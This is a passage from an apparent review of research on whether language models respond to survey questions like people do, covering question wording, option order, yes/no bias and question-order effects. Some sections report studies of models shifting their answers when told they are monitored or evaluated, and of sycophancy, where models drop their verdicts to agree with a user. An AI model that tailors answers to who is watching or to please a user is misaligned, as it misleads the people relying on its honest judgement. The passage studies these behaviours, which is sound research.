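### Which explanation fits the shift?

Putting 20 items in a prompt can make the questionnaire more recognisable, but it also makes the prompt longer and adds the model's earlier answers to the text from which it predicts later ones. A run of fours and fives may therefore make another five more likely. Salecha and colleagues' single-item check suggests that these last two changes are not the whole explanation, because a lone item has no answers before it and one added sentence hardly lengthens the prompt.

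O'Malley raises two other possibilities. A longer clinical prompt might lead a model to answer more formally, whoever is reading, or a mixture of positive and negative items might draw answers toward the middle of the scale. The second possibility fits some of the anxiety and depression scores in his study, which started high, but not GPT-4's personality scores, which were near the middle when items were given one at a time and moved away from it when they were given in batches.

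The shift is also hard to explain with the fixed-character account, at least in its simplest form. A model with the same agreeable character in every prompt should give agreeable answers to single items as well, but GPT-4 mostly gave middling ones. A defender could reply that the model leans toward agreeable answers all along, but that a single statement gives too little context for the lean to show, and further items provide that context.

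Different experiments would separate these accounts. The table shows what each one predicts, in its simple form, for the same items.

| Change to the prompt | Reaction to an audience | Fixed character | Longer context | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround one item with neutral text as long as the questionnaire | No shift | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| Compare the first answer in a batch with the answer to that item alone | Shift | No shift | Shift | No shift |
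| Keep the length the same, but change who will read the answers | Shift | No shift | No shift | No shift |

O'Malley proposes a version of the test with neutral text. Comparing first answers would need no new data if the original records show the order of the items, since shuffling puts different items first in different batches.

The last row matters most for comparisons with human surveys. A label such as "personality survey" identifies the kind of text but not who will see the answers. In Pew Research Center's experiment, web and phone respondents all knew they were taking a survey, yet the web respondents gave less flattering answers about their families. The human effect depends on having a person at the other end, and neither the batches nor the label varies that. Salecha and colleagues describe the cause as an implicit awareness of being evaluated, but their evidence supports only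 the narrower claim that recognisable personality tests get more desirable answers.

### Evidence for a built-in lean

Some studies find that models give socially desirable answers even without varying the apparent audience. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* is the most useful of these because Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave the same vignettes to people and to eleven models. Respondents judged these short descriptions of invented people, which varied in gender, nationality, religion, job and other details. About 500 people took part in each of four online surveys, on subjects such as hiring and fair pay.

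Earlier survey research found that vignettes reduce social desirability bias in people. Someone asked directly about Muslims can easily give the approved answer, but someone judging a whole person described in a vignette may not notice which detail the researcher is interested in. German respondents in this study placed Muslims, and people from mainly Muslim countries, at a greater social distance. Some models did the reverse, rating Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians.

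The effect was strongest in instruction-tuned models and for familiar subjects such as gender and race. Negative biases against marginalised groups persisted in tasks that measured bias less explicitly. Weeber and colleagues suspect that mentioning such a group triggers behaviour learned late in training. This fits a built-in lean towards answers that look good, since nothing in the vignettes suggests an interviewer. It could also fit the models recognising a test, because a description that lists someone's sex, religion and nationality looks a lot like a test for prejudice. Either way, a technique that gets franker answers from people did not get them from these models.

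A high average on a social desirability scale is weaker evidence of shading. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o tends to score high on social desirability when it simulates samples of people. Either a fixed character or a reaction to a familiar psychological test would produce that result.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten questions from the American National Election Studies as respondents with given demographic profiles. The models chose socially desirable options more often than the real respondents did. For example, the team classed "increase" as the desirable answer to a question about spending to help people pay for health insurance. But on every question where the team could identify a desirable answer, left-leaning respondents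 also favoured that answer more, so a liberal slant alone would produce the same results.

### Changing who is listening

Few experiments vary the audience itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a mode experiment with people. The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 that must vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. It gives the model a private preference for one fruit and states that the colleagues the model asked prefer the other. The conditions differ in one sentence, which describes either a secret ballot or a named one in which the group can see each vote.

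Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often under the named ballot. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the names but switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to the named ballot, the performance review, the prospect of working with the same colleagues again, or a statement that those colleagues had seen the room and knew more about it.

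That is evidence that the described audience can change a model's answer to the same question, and a fixed character can't explain the change. But the question has no approved answer except the one the colleagues supply, so the experiment measures going along with a group rather than shading toward general social norms. The team repeated each prompt 120 times, but mostly at settings that make the output almost identical, and we can learn little from the repetitions about how the result would hold up with other wordings or topics.

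In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) described the observer more explicitly. They had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence is conscious, and told them that human researchers, an automated auditor or nobody was monitoring them. Over a debate, the models' vocabulary became 24 to 25 percent more varied under ordinary monitoring and 22 percent more varied under the automated auditor. When the prompt described researchers as an audience that was not monitoring, the increase was 18 percent and the messages were longer. The differences between conditions are modest (p = 0.031 overall) and concern style, so a survey researcher can't infer from them whether a monitored model would claim to drink less.

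Reassurance has been less effective with models than research on people might suggest. Chapala and colleagues added an introduction encouraging sincere answers, but it did not systematically improve the results. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model as the respondent, worked better. That change alone reliably reduced the excess of desirable answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Indirect questions also help people answer frankly, but with models the new wording may help because it asks for a prediction about someone else.

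### When the asker states an opinion

Interviewers are supposed to keep their views to themselves, so respondents can only guess at them, but chat users often state theirs. A model's tendency to go along with a user's stated views is called sycophancy. Okada and colleagues distinguish it from social desirability bias, in which answers follow broad norms rather than the views of a particular user. A Republican who softens a harsh opinion of Hillary Clinton for an unknown interviewer is doing something between the two.

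Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured sycophancy in eleven recent models, using 240 short moral scenarios. The model sees its own earlier verdict that an action was wrong or acceptable, then a line from the user, then a request to answer again. The control condition omits only the user's line. The line's effect is the difference between the two conditions in how often the verdict changes.

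A fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control condition. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 26 points more often, Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 3, and Claude Opus 5 did not move. Disputing the answer without offering another one produced a very different ranking, with GPT-5 mini moving by 5 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 15. A model that resists one kind of social pressure may therefore give way to another, which a single sycophancy score would hide.

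The effects were also about 40 points larger on scenarios where the model's repeated answers were close to evenly split than on those where it always gave the same verdict. If this carries over to opinion surveys, a user's stated view would matter most on questions where the model has no settled answer. However, the experiment resembles an argument more than an interview, because the user gives an opinion only after the model has answered.

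### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies uses the same questions for people and models while varying the audience for both. Weeber and colleagues match the questions but survey all the people online. Bito and colleagues vary the audience but have no human participants, and rely on older psychological research for how people respond.

Methods from studies of people would be easy to reuse with models. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* places some participants in a job-selection setting to induce desirable answers, then uses a 13-item scale of approved but unlikely behaviour to check whether the setting had that effect. A prompt could describe the same setting to a model. For opinion research, Pew's phone and web questions would be better still, because the differences between people's phone and web answers are already known and vary by topic. A model that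 reacted to an interviewer as people do would report much more satisfaction with family life when the prompt described a phone call than when it described a private web form, but about the same personal happiness and religious attendance. If its answers rose similarly on every flattering item, that would suggest a general response to cues of evaluation that has little in common with how people react to an interviewer.

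## Do wording and the list of answers affect models as they affect people?

Even if a model never reacted to an audience, its answers would still depend on the wording of the question and the list of options. People's answers depend on these too, and survey researchers have measured by how much since about 1940. They split a sample at random, give each half a different version of one question, and compare the results. Anyone can repeat such an experiment on a model by editing the prompt, and so test fairly directly whether the same change shifts the model's answers in the same direction as people's.

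### Two experiments with people

In 1940, the pollster Donald Rugg asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow them, 62 percent said no. When asked whether it should forbid them, 46 percent said yes. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the verb alone made a 16-point difference.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and discuss it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant by then, but the gap between the two wordings remained. In 1974, about 44 percent would not allow such speeches, while about 28 percent would forbid them. The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people without a strong view tend to say no to both questions.

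Wording had an even larger effect in the General Social Survey in the mid-1980s, when respondents were asked whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. Between 20 and 25 percent said it spent too little on "welfare", compared with 63 to 65 percent for "assistance to the poor". Kenneth Rasinski, a psychologist who helped develop the four-step account of survey answers, analysed these results in 1989. The gap of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the largest phone–web difference in Pew's 2014 experiment.

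The experiment with "forbid" and "not allow" is a cleaner test of whether wording alone matters than the one with "welfare", because nothing in the meaning of "forbid" and "not allow" justifies a different answer. "Welfare" calls to mind particular programmes and the people thought to use them, so someone can sensibly want less welfare and more help for the poor. A model that answers those two questions differently might be reproducing a real difference in American opinion.

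People also ignore many changes to a question. A misspelling in a question about free speech, for example, doesn't change their answer. A human-like respondent would therefore have to react to a change of verb but not to a typo.

### Five human effects and three kinds of typo

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to changes in wording and in the list of answers. They built 2,578 pairs of questions, each with an original and a changed version. Five types of change are known to affect people's answers: swapping "allow" and "forbid", inviting agreement, reversing the order of the options, dropping the "don't know" option, and adding or removing a middle option. Three other types are harmless misspellings, such as two swapped letters. They collected 50 answers to every question from each of nine models, including versions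 of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

For the forbid/allow effect, the team defines the shift as the number of "no" answers to the "allow" version minus the number of "yes" answers to the "forbid" version. If a model answers "no" to "allow" 30 times out of 50 and "yes" to "forbid" 22 times out of 50, the shift is 8 answers, or 16 percentage points. A positive shift is in the same direction as the effect in people. The team then averages the shifts over all forbid/allow pairs and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

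No model reacted to all five changes as people do, and every model reacted to typos. A model that shifted in the human direction on one effect could therefore have done so because it is sensitive to edits in general. The team took the human directions from older survey research and did not test its own question pairs on people, so the comparison covers the direction of each effect but not its exact size.

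If a model shifts by 16 points in the human direction on one pair and by 16 points the other way on the next, the average is zero and the test finds no effect. A non-significant result therefore means that the model has no consistent reaction, though its answers may still shift a lot on individual pairs.

Chat training made the Llama 2 models react less like people. The chat versions reacted less than the base versions to the five changes that affect people, and more to misspellings. Saturation, in which a model puts almost all its probability on one option, can be at most part of the explanation. It might account for the weaker reaction, because a small influence can't change a nearly certain answer, but it should also have made the chat models less sensitive to misspellings.

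Models that came closer to the human distribution of opinions were not reliably better at reproducing human response effects. A good match on the original wording is therefore little evidence that a model can stand in for respondents when a pollster wants to know how new wording would change their answers.

The test for acquiescence, one of the five, has a flaw that may have hidden an effect. The team turned questions with two options into negative yes/no questions. For example, a choice between mainly sharing and mainly receiving news became a question that opens with "wouldn't you say". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) objects that "yes" and "no" are ambiguous replies to such questions, and he considers the 176 questions used too few.

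### A preference for the letter "A"

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the option letters in a prompt matter by giving 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the U.S. Census Bureau. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income. The models included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, and ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

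The team shows each question under many orders of the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that every answer takes its turn as "A". For questions with up to six options they use every possible order, except with OpenAI's models, where cost limited them to 50. A model that attended only to content would choose "A" exactly as often as any other letter on average. The *A-bias* is the deviation from that:

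A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

Here P("A") is the average probability of the letter "A" over all orders, and k is the number of options.

Suppose that, on the question about sex, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.80 when A is "male" and 0.70 when A is "female". The average is 0.75, and with two options the A-bias is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A researcher who used only the first order would report that the model answers "male" 80 percent of the time. One who used only the second would report 30 percent. The average over both orders, which the team calls the adjusted response, is (0.80 + 0.30) / 2, or 55 percent.

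GPT-2 appears to represent a population with too many men when the answers are in the census questionnaire's order, and one with too many women when that order is reversed.

All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which gave the same letter nearly every time. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

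Models' preference for the answer labelled "A" differs from human primacy, which is a reaction to an option's place in the list. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the letter "A" to other places in the list, the models still preferred it. The models were reacting to the letter as well as the position, and most human questionnaires have no equivalent of the letter.

### What remains after averaging

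Once the team had removed the effects of order and labels, the base models' answers depended very little on the question. The team describes this with normalised entropy, which runs from 0, when all the probability is on one option, to 1, when every option has the same share. Among Americans, answers to the question about sex have an entropy close to 1, because there are about as many men as women. Answers to the question about having given birth in the past 12 months have a low entropy, because most people answer no.

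The base models didn't reproduce that difference. Before averaging, entropy rose with model size on every question. After averaging, it was about 1 for every base model on every question. The apparent differences between small and large base models came mostly from their different preferences for answer letters.

However, two very different models can produce an even result after averaging over the answer orders. One has no preference and gives both options a probability of 0.5 in every order. The other always answers "A" regardless of content, so each option gets a probability of 1 when it is first and 0 when it is second, which also averages to 0.5. Only the unadjusted results show which kind of model it is.

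In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran surveys from 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. On a question about political orientation, 99.6 percent of the model's answers were conservative. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, 99.3 percent were liberal. Averaging the two orders would give about 50 percent conservatives, which looks like an evenly divided population, even though the answers were nearly unanimous within each order.

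The political label also had little to do with the rest of the answers. Whether the model chose "liberal" or "conservative" in a run, it gave right-leaning answers on a questionnaire about moral values. In people, political identity and moral values usually go together. A researcher who sorted these runs into liberals and conservatives would instead have grouped them by the order in which the answer options were listed.

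On several other questions, the model gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs, and most of those answers stayed the same when the order changed. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and morality as if they had a right answer. Because of this effect, six of the 14 studies had too little variation to analyse.

The census questions are also an odd test because a model hasn't given birth and has no income, and the prompt doesn't describe anybody who has. An even split could be defensible when a question is about nobody in particular, although "no" is far more likely for a random American, and a model that drew on population statistics would reflect that. The split is more clearly a failure for someone who wants to simulate a population than for someone who wants to know which answers the model itself leans toward.

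### Why a group can look well represented

Evenly split model answers distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while group X splits 55 to 45 and group Y splits 80 to 20. The model is 5 points from X and 30 points from Y, so X gets a much better similarity score. But the model would be just as close to X if X's majority were reversed, at 45 to 55. The score depends only on how evenly each group is divided, and the model's 50–50 split carries no information about what either group thinks.

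Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, across the models and subgroups they examined, the models seemed to represent a group better the closer its answers were to an even split. They found the same pattern when they moved from the census to opinion questions, using 60 American demographic groups for OpinionQA and 60 national populations for GlobalOpinionQA.

This gives a less interesting explanation for some well-known results. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best match people who have low incomes, are politically moderate, or are Protestant or Catholic, and poorly match people over 65 and the widowed. In those polls, the well-matched groups are the ones whose answers are closest to an even split, compared with other groups in the same demographic category, and the over-65s and the widowed are furthest from it. A model that answered at random would produce much the same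 ranking, so the ranking is no evidence that the training data is the cause. The training data could still play a part, since older people write less of the internet.

Instruction-tuned models fit this account less well. The entropy of their answers varied more from question to question than that of base models, so the content of the question seems to have affected their answers more. Their entropy was still generally higher than that of the census answers, and the additional variation didn't consistently bring the models closer to the American population. Instruction tuning clearly helped only in models with about 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

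Three of the largest instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, also broke the pattern on OpinionQA before the team averaged over answer orders, since how well they matched a group did not depend on how evenly that group was divided. The uniformity explanation is therefore strong for base models but weaker for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people now use. It can't explain answers as lopsided as the one Durmus and colleagues recorded on democracy and the economy, where the model put 1.35 percent on the economy. For such answers, a better question is whether the same option would have won under another order.

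### From the first option to the last

A later study found that models favored answers at the other end of the list. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, along with eleven changed versions of each question. Five changes affect the answer options or the text around them, five affect the wording or spelling of the question, and one combines a paraphrase with a reversed list. Each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 answers.

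All nine models chose the same answer more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 21 times as often. Since the frequency can't exceed 100 percent, the model must have chosen the answer less than 5 percent of the time when it came first.

The team expected primacy but found recency, which is typical of people who hear a list, although the models received the options as text. This result does not show that models process a prompt as if they were listening to it, because recency in listeners comes from memory, and the whole list stays in the model's prompt.

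The result may also depend on how the team numbered the options. According to the team's description of the method, "1" always stood for the first option, but in its worked example each answer keeps its number, so the reversed list ends with "1 = Very important". If the answers kept their numbers, the shift can only come from position. If the team renumbered the list, the shift could also come from a preference for certain numbers, similar to the preference for "A".

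That makes the two studies hard to reconcile. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues labeled the answers with letters and read off first-token probabilities, while Rupprecht and colleagues used numbers and had the models write out a label. The studies also used different models. A model could prefer both the letter "A" and the last answer in the list, and these preferences would counteract each other in the census order, where "A" comes first.

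Other changes to the answer list produced less consistent results. Adding a middle option to scales that lacked one moved the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B toward the centre, as it tends to do with people's answers. The remaining models reacted inconsistently or not at all. Removing the "don't know" option barely affected the larger models and moved the answers of some smaller ones slightly toward the centre.

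Paraphrasing the question changed most models' answers more than replacing single words with synonyms did. Combining a paraphrase with a reversed list of answers had the largest effect on every model except Phi-3.5-mini. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question, although researchers usually treat paraphrasing as harmless. Another model wrote them and the team checked them by hand, but the team's own example turns a question about how important family is "in your life" into one that asks for a rating on a scale with only the two ends named. A person might also answer that version slightly differently.

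*The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight different prompts led to inconsistent answers on 56.3 percent of 249 World Values Survey questions. Most of the disagreement was small, since more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours for 95.5 percent of the questions. A one-step difference hardly matters on a ten-point scale, but on a four-point scale it can turn approval into disapproval.

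### Are larger models more stable?

Rupprecht and colleagues recommend larger models because they were more robust. In many conditions, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers to the original and changed versions of more than half of the questions. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same distribution less than 5 percent of the time.

This measure favours models that give the same answer every time. A small model that splits its answers 60 to 40 between two options, and doesn't react to a change at all, would produce the same count in two rounds of 25 answers only about one time in nine. A model that always chooses the same option would produce the same count every time. The team found that smaller models varied more when asked the same question repeatedly, so part of their apparent sensitivity to wording is probably this random variation.

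A large model can also hide a real sensitivity behind a settled answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas and worked out how to separate the two. He first had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales. The difference between the ratings, θ, runs from −1 to +1 and indicates which course the model favours without using a yes/no question. He then modelled the probability that the model endorses one course in a yes/no question as

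p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The sign is plus when the form of the question pulls toward that course and minus when it pulls away. The quantity m is the strength of that pull, and s describes how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other.

With m = 0.1 and s = 0.1, a model that is exactly undecided (θ = 0) endorses the course with probability σ(1) = 0.73 under one form of the question and σ(−1) = 0.27 under the other, a difference of 46 points. On a dilemma where the same model clearly favours the course (θ = 0.6), the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.993, a difference of less than 1 point, even though the pull is the same. A test made up of easy questions would therefore find almost no effect, and the researcher might wrongly call the model robust.

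The fitted values show that this happens with real models. GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning switched off, had a small m even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so its answers could easily have shifted but didn't. Gemini 3 Flash also looked steady overall, but it was close to undecided on only three. According to the fit, its steady results came from two large opposing pulls, one toward the word "no" and one toward the first option. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, the verdicts switched too abruptly for Huang to tell how strong the pull was.

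This conflicts with Tjuatja and colleagues' finding that models were less likely to show a significant shift when they were more uncertain about the original question. The two results may involve different kinds of uncertainty. If a model consistently rates two courses almost equally, it has made a settled judgement that both are about equally good. An even spread over 50 answers from an older model may only mean that the question had little influence on the output, in which case changing a word would have little influence either. The older study also looked for average shifts in one direction, which are harder to detect when answers are noisy.

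### Does a model lean toward "yes" or "no"?

Braun cites an estimate that puts acquiescence in people at about 10 percent. He tested for the same tendency in five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is a definition, have correct answers, unlike opinion questions.

Braun asked about each text in several ways. In the neutral prompt, he named two options, such as "valid" and "void". In other prompts, he asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether it disagreed. In English, the models rejected the first option 31 to 203 percent more often when he asked a plain yes/no question than when he used the neutral prompt. He concludes that models tend to answer "no", whatever the word means in context.

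His counts support the first half of this better than the second. The table gives them as percentages of the 3,394 English texts.

| Model | Second option, neutral prompt | "No" to the plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 67 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 42 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 75 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 38 | 92 |
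| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 42 | 57 |

A consistent respondent who agrees with 67 percent of the statements should disagree with the other 33 percent, so the last two columns should add up to 100. For the first four models they add up to between 120 and 130, so these models answered "yes" to both questions about at least a fifth of the texts. A lean toward "no" would have made the sum smaller than 100. By this comparison, these four models leaned toward "yes" by 10 to 15 points per question, and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way.

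Braun reached the opposite conclusion because he compared how often models answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often they chose the second option under the neutral prompt. But answering "no" to that question means accepting the first option, and all five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option under the neutral prompt.

In the English counts, the models rejected the first option more often whenever the prompt asked them to judge it alone. They may have favored the first-named option in the neutral prompt, a preference that would disappear once the prompt named only one. Or they may apply a stricter standard to a claim than to a choice between two labels. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the neutral prompt always named the options in the same order.

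Little of this carries over to the other languages. In German, the sum of the two "yes" percentages ranges from 85 for Mistral to 134 for Llama 3.3 70B. In Polish, it is above 100 for all five models and as high as 162. The same model can therefore lean toward "yes" in one language and toward "no" in another. That would be a serious problem for a study like GlobalOpinionQA if it translated its questions to compare countries.

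### The direction depends on the model

More recent work makes it look unlikely that all models lean toward "yes" or that all lean toward "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short logic questions. A typical question states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that this person might be there. The same inference appears with "Is it true that", "Is it false that" and several other openings, so the correct answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no".

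Most of the models had a fixed preference for one word, and some strongly preferred "yes" while others strongly preferred "no". To avoid mistaking such a preference for skill, the team scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" is correct and one on questions where "no" is. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100 percent on the first kind and 0 on the second, so it scores 0 even though its average might be 50 percent. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance on this score.

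The preference clearly isn't an opinion, because these questions have right answers, but on a survey question without one it would look exactly like an opinion. The form of the negation also mattered. Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions that mean the same, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". The forbid/allow gap among people is about a quarter of the largest of these gaps, though it is a shift in opinion rather than a loss of accuracy.

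Huang goes further and tests why a model leans toward "yes". The model may favor the word itself, its position in the list, which is usually first, or the answer that affirms whatever the question proposes. To separate the word from the position, he asks the model whether it approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it, each time with "yes" first and with "no" first. A model with a consistent view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other in either order. He then replaces the words with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and varies which label stands for the affirmative answer and where it appears. If the preference remains through all these changes, it is a preference for affirming what the question proposes.

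The table gives the results for three models, two of them with reasoning switched off. Figures range from −1 to +1. A word effect of −0.70 means that the model endorsed a course of action 70 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Positive figures show a bias toward "yes", the first option or the affirmative answer.

| Model | Combined effect in yes/no questions | Word | Position | Affirming, with neutral labels |
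|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and the last option but had no clear preference for denying what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost free of bias in ordinary yes/no questions, but when the answers had neutral labels, it strongly favoured affirming what the question proposed, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Something in the yes/no version must offset this bias, perhaps a tendency to avoid the word "yes".

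This second kind of preference is the result closest to human acquiescence, since it concerns agreement rather than a particular word. It is also the one a researcher is most likely to miss, because the common check of reversing the options and asking about both approval and opposition would show strong bias in Sonnet 4.5 and almost none in Luna.

The figures for the two Claude models rest on fewer usable replies than planned, but the effects are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion. The choice of questions is a more serious limit. The dilemmas involve sacrificing one person to save others and similar conflicts, and many of them are well known. Huang collected no new human answers, but he cites Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that models gave the same answer, "yes" or "no", to both versions of such questions far more often than people's reactions to framing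 would suggest.

Neither the age nor the size of a model predicted which effects it had. In the yes/no questions, Google's Gemini models favoured the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. This pattern held only for that format, since the same model could favour the opposite end when the labels changed. It would therefore be wrong to say that Gemini models generally show primacy and Claude models recency, or that language models in general show either one.

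Reasoning before answering reduced the largest effects. In Sonnet 4.5, the combined effect shrank by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect but not the preference for a word. Requesting a little reasoning often had no effect because, at the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5 percent of the questions. A study that reports only the reasoning setting can therefore compare two practically identical conditions.

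### Equal totals, different reactions

Comparing people and models on a single measure of sensitivity to question form can hide differences in which changes affect them. Suppose people's answers shift by 16 points when "allow" becomes "forbid" and not at all when a word is misspelled, while a model's answers shift by 16 points for the misspelling and not at all for the change of verb. The average shift is 8 points for both, even though they react to different changes.

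Averages also don't show the direction of a bias. If readers choose the first of two options 10 points too often and a model chooses the second 10 points too often, their biases are equal in size. But their answers will differ by 20 points, even if they would agree without the bias. Two equally sensitive respondents can therefore differ more than a sensitive respondent and an unbiased one.

A model can respond to a change of wording in the same direction as people but much more strongly. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an experiment in which one group decides which of two parents should get custody of a child and another decides which should be denied it. The model shifted in the same direction as participants in the original study, but its standardised effect was 2.11, compared with their 0.35. A much larger repetition with people found an effect of −0.13, slightly in the opposite direction.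 Checking only the direction against the original study would therefore make the model seem human-like, even though the later participants did not show the original effect.

These differences matter most to a pollster who wants to test two wordings on a model before paying for fieldwork. The pollster needs to know which wording will shift people's answers and in which direction. A model whose overall sensitivity matched people's could still change its answers in response to a harmless paraphrase and fail to show the effect of "forbid".

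Simulating more respondents doesn't solve the problem, because the same model answers for every persona. In a human sample, wording can shift the result by 16 points even when most people would give the same answer to both versions. If a model tends to choose the last option, that tendency can affect all of a thousand personas. Rupprecht and colleagues didn't use personas and leave open whether personas would make the answers steadier.

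Researchers also cannot reuse a correction designed for human surveys. Someone who knows that people reading a list favour the first options might lower the share of those options in web survey results. The same correction would increase the error for the nine models that favoured the last option.

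## Do earlier questions affect models as they affect people?

In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. The table gives the percentage who said yes, as Kang reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026).

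| | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest and trustworthy | 50 | 57 |
| Gore is honest and trustworthy | 60 | 68 |

Gore's rating was 18 points higher than Clinton's when each man was asked about first (68 to 50), but only 3 points higher when each was asked about second (60 to 57). Each man's rating moved toward the other's when it came second, as if people wanted their two answers to fit together.

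This makes it unclear which human figure a model should match. A model that receives only the question about Clinton is like a respondent who hears it first, so it should be compared with the 50 percent figure. If the archive has only the 57 percent figure, from people who had already rated Gore, 7 points of any gap come from question order. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA often have this problem, because most of their human answers come from the middle of a questionnaire, while the model gets each question on its own.

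Researchers can also put a whole questionnaire into one prompt or ask the questions one at a time in a conversation. These arrangements differ in what can influence an answer.

| | Earlier questions | Own earlier answers | Later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in an interview | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model, each question alone | No | No | No |
| Model, all questions in one prompt | Yes | Yes, as it writes them | Yes |
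| Model, conversation | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the conversation matches an interview in all three columns. When all the questions are in one prompt, even the first answer can depend on the last question, which a telephone respondent hasn't heard when answering the first.

### A regularity in people's answers

Order effects vary in size and direction from one pair of questions to the next, so it is hard to say in general what a human-like order effect would be. Survey data do contain one regularity that holds across many pairs. Take two yes/no questions, A and B. The *QQ equality* (for "quantum question") states that the chance of a respondent giving different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders. Kang measures departures from it with

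q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first)

and the equality holds when q is zero. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the chance of different answers was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The gap is less than half a percentage point, although the two ratings moved by 7 and 8 points.

Asking about Gore first raised both men's ratings, which can happen without changing the number of people who trust only one of them. Suppose that, of 100 people asked about Gore second, 45 trust both men, 33 trust neither and 22 trust only one. If asking about Gore first moves 10 people from trusting neither to trusting both, each man's rating rises by 10 points, but 22 people still trust only one.

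The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state that produces the next answer. The prediction has no parameters that could be adjusted to fit the data. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues later found that it held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

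Kang shows that a much simpler process produces the same equality. Suppose respondents repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If u and v are the shares who say yes to A and to B when each comes first, the chance of different answers is

(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)]

in both orders, because swapping u and v changes nothing. With u = 0.50, v = 0.70 and r = 0.20, that chance is 0.40 either way. The ratings still move toward each other, with A rising from 50 to 54 percent when it comes second and B falling from 70 to 66.

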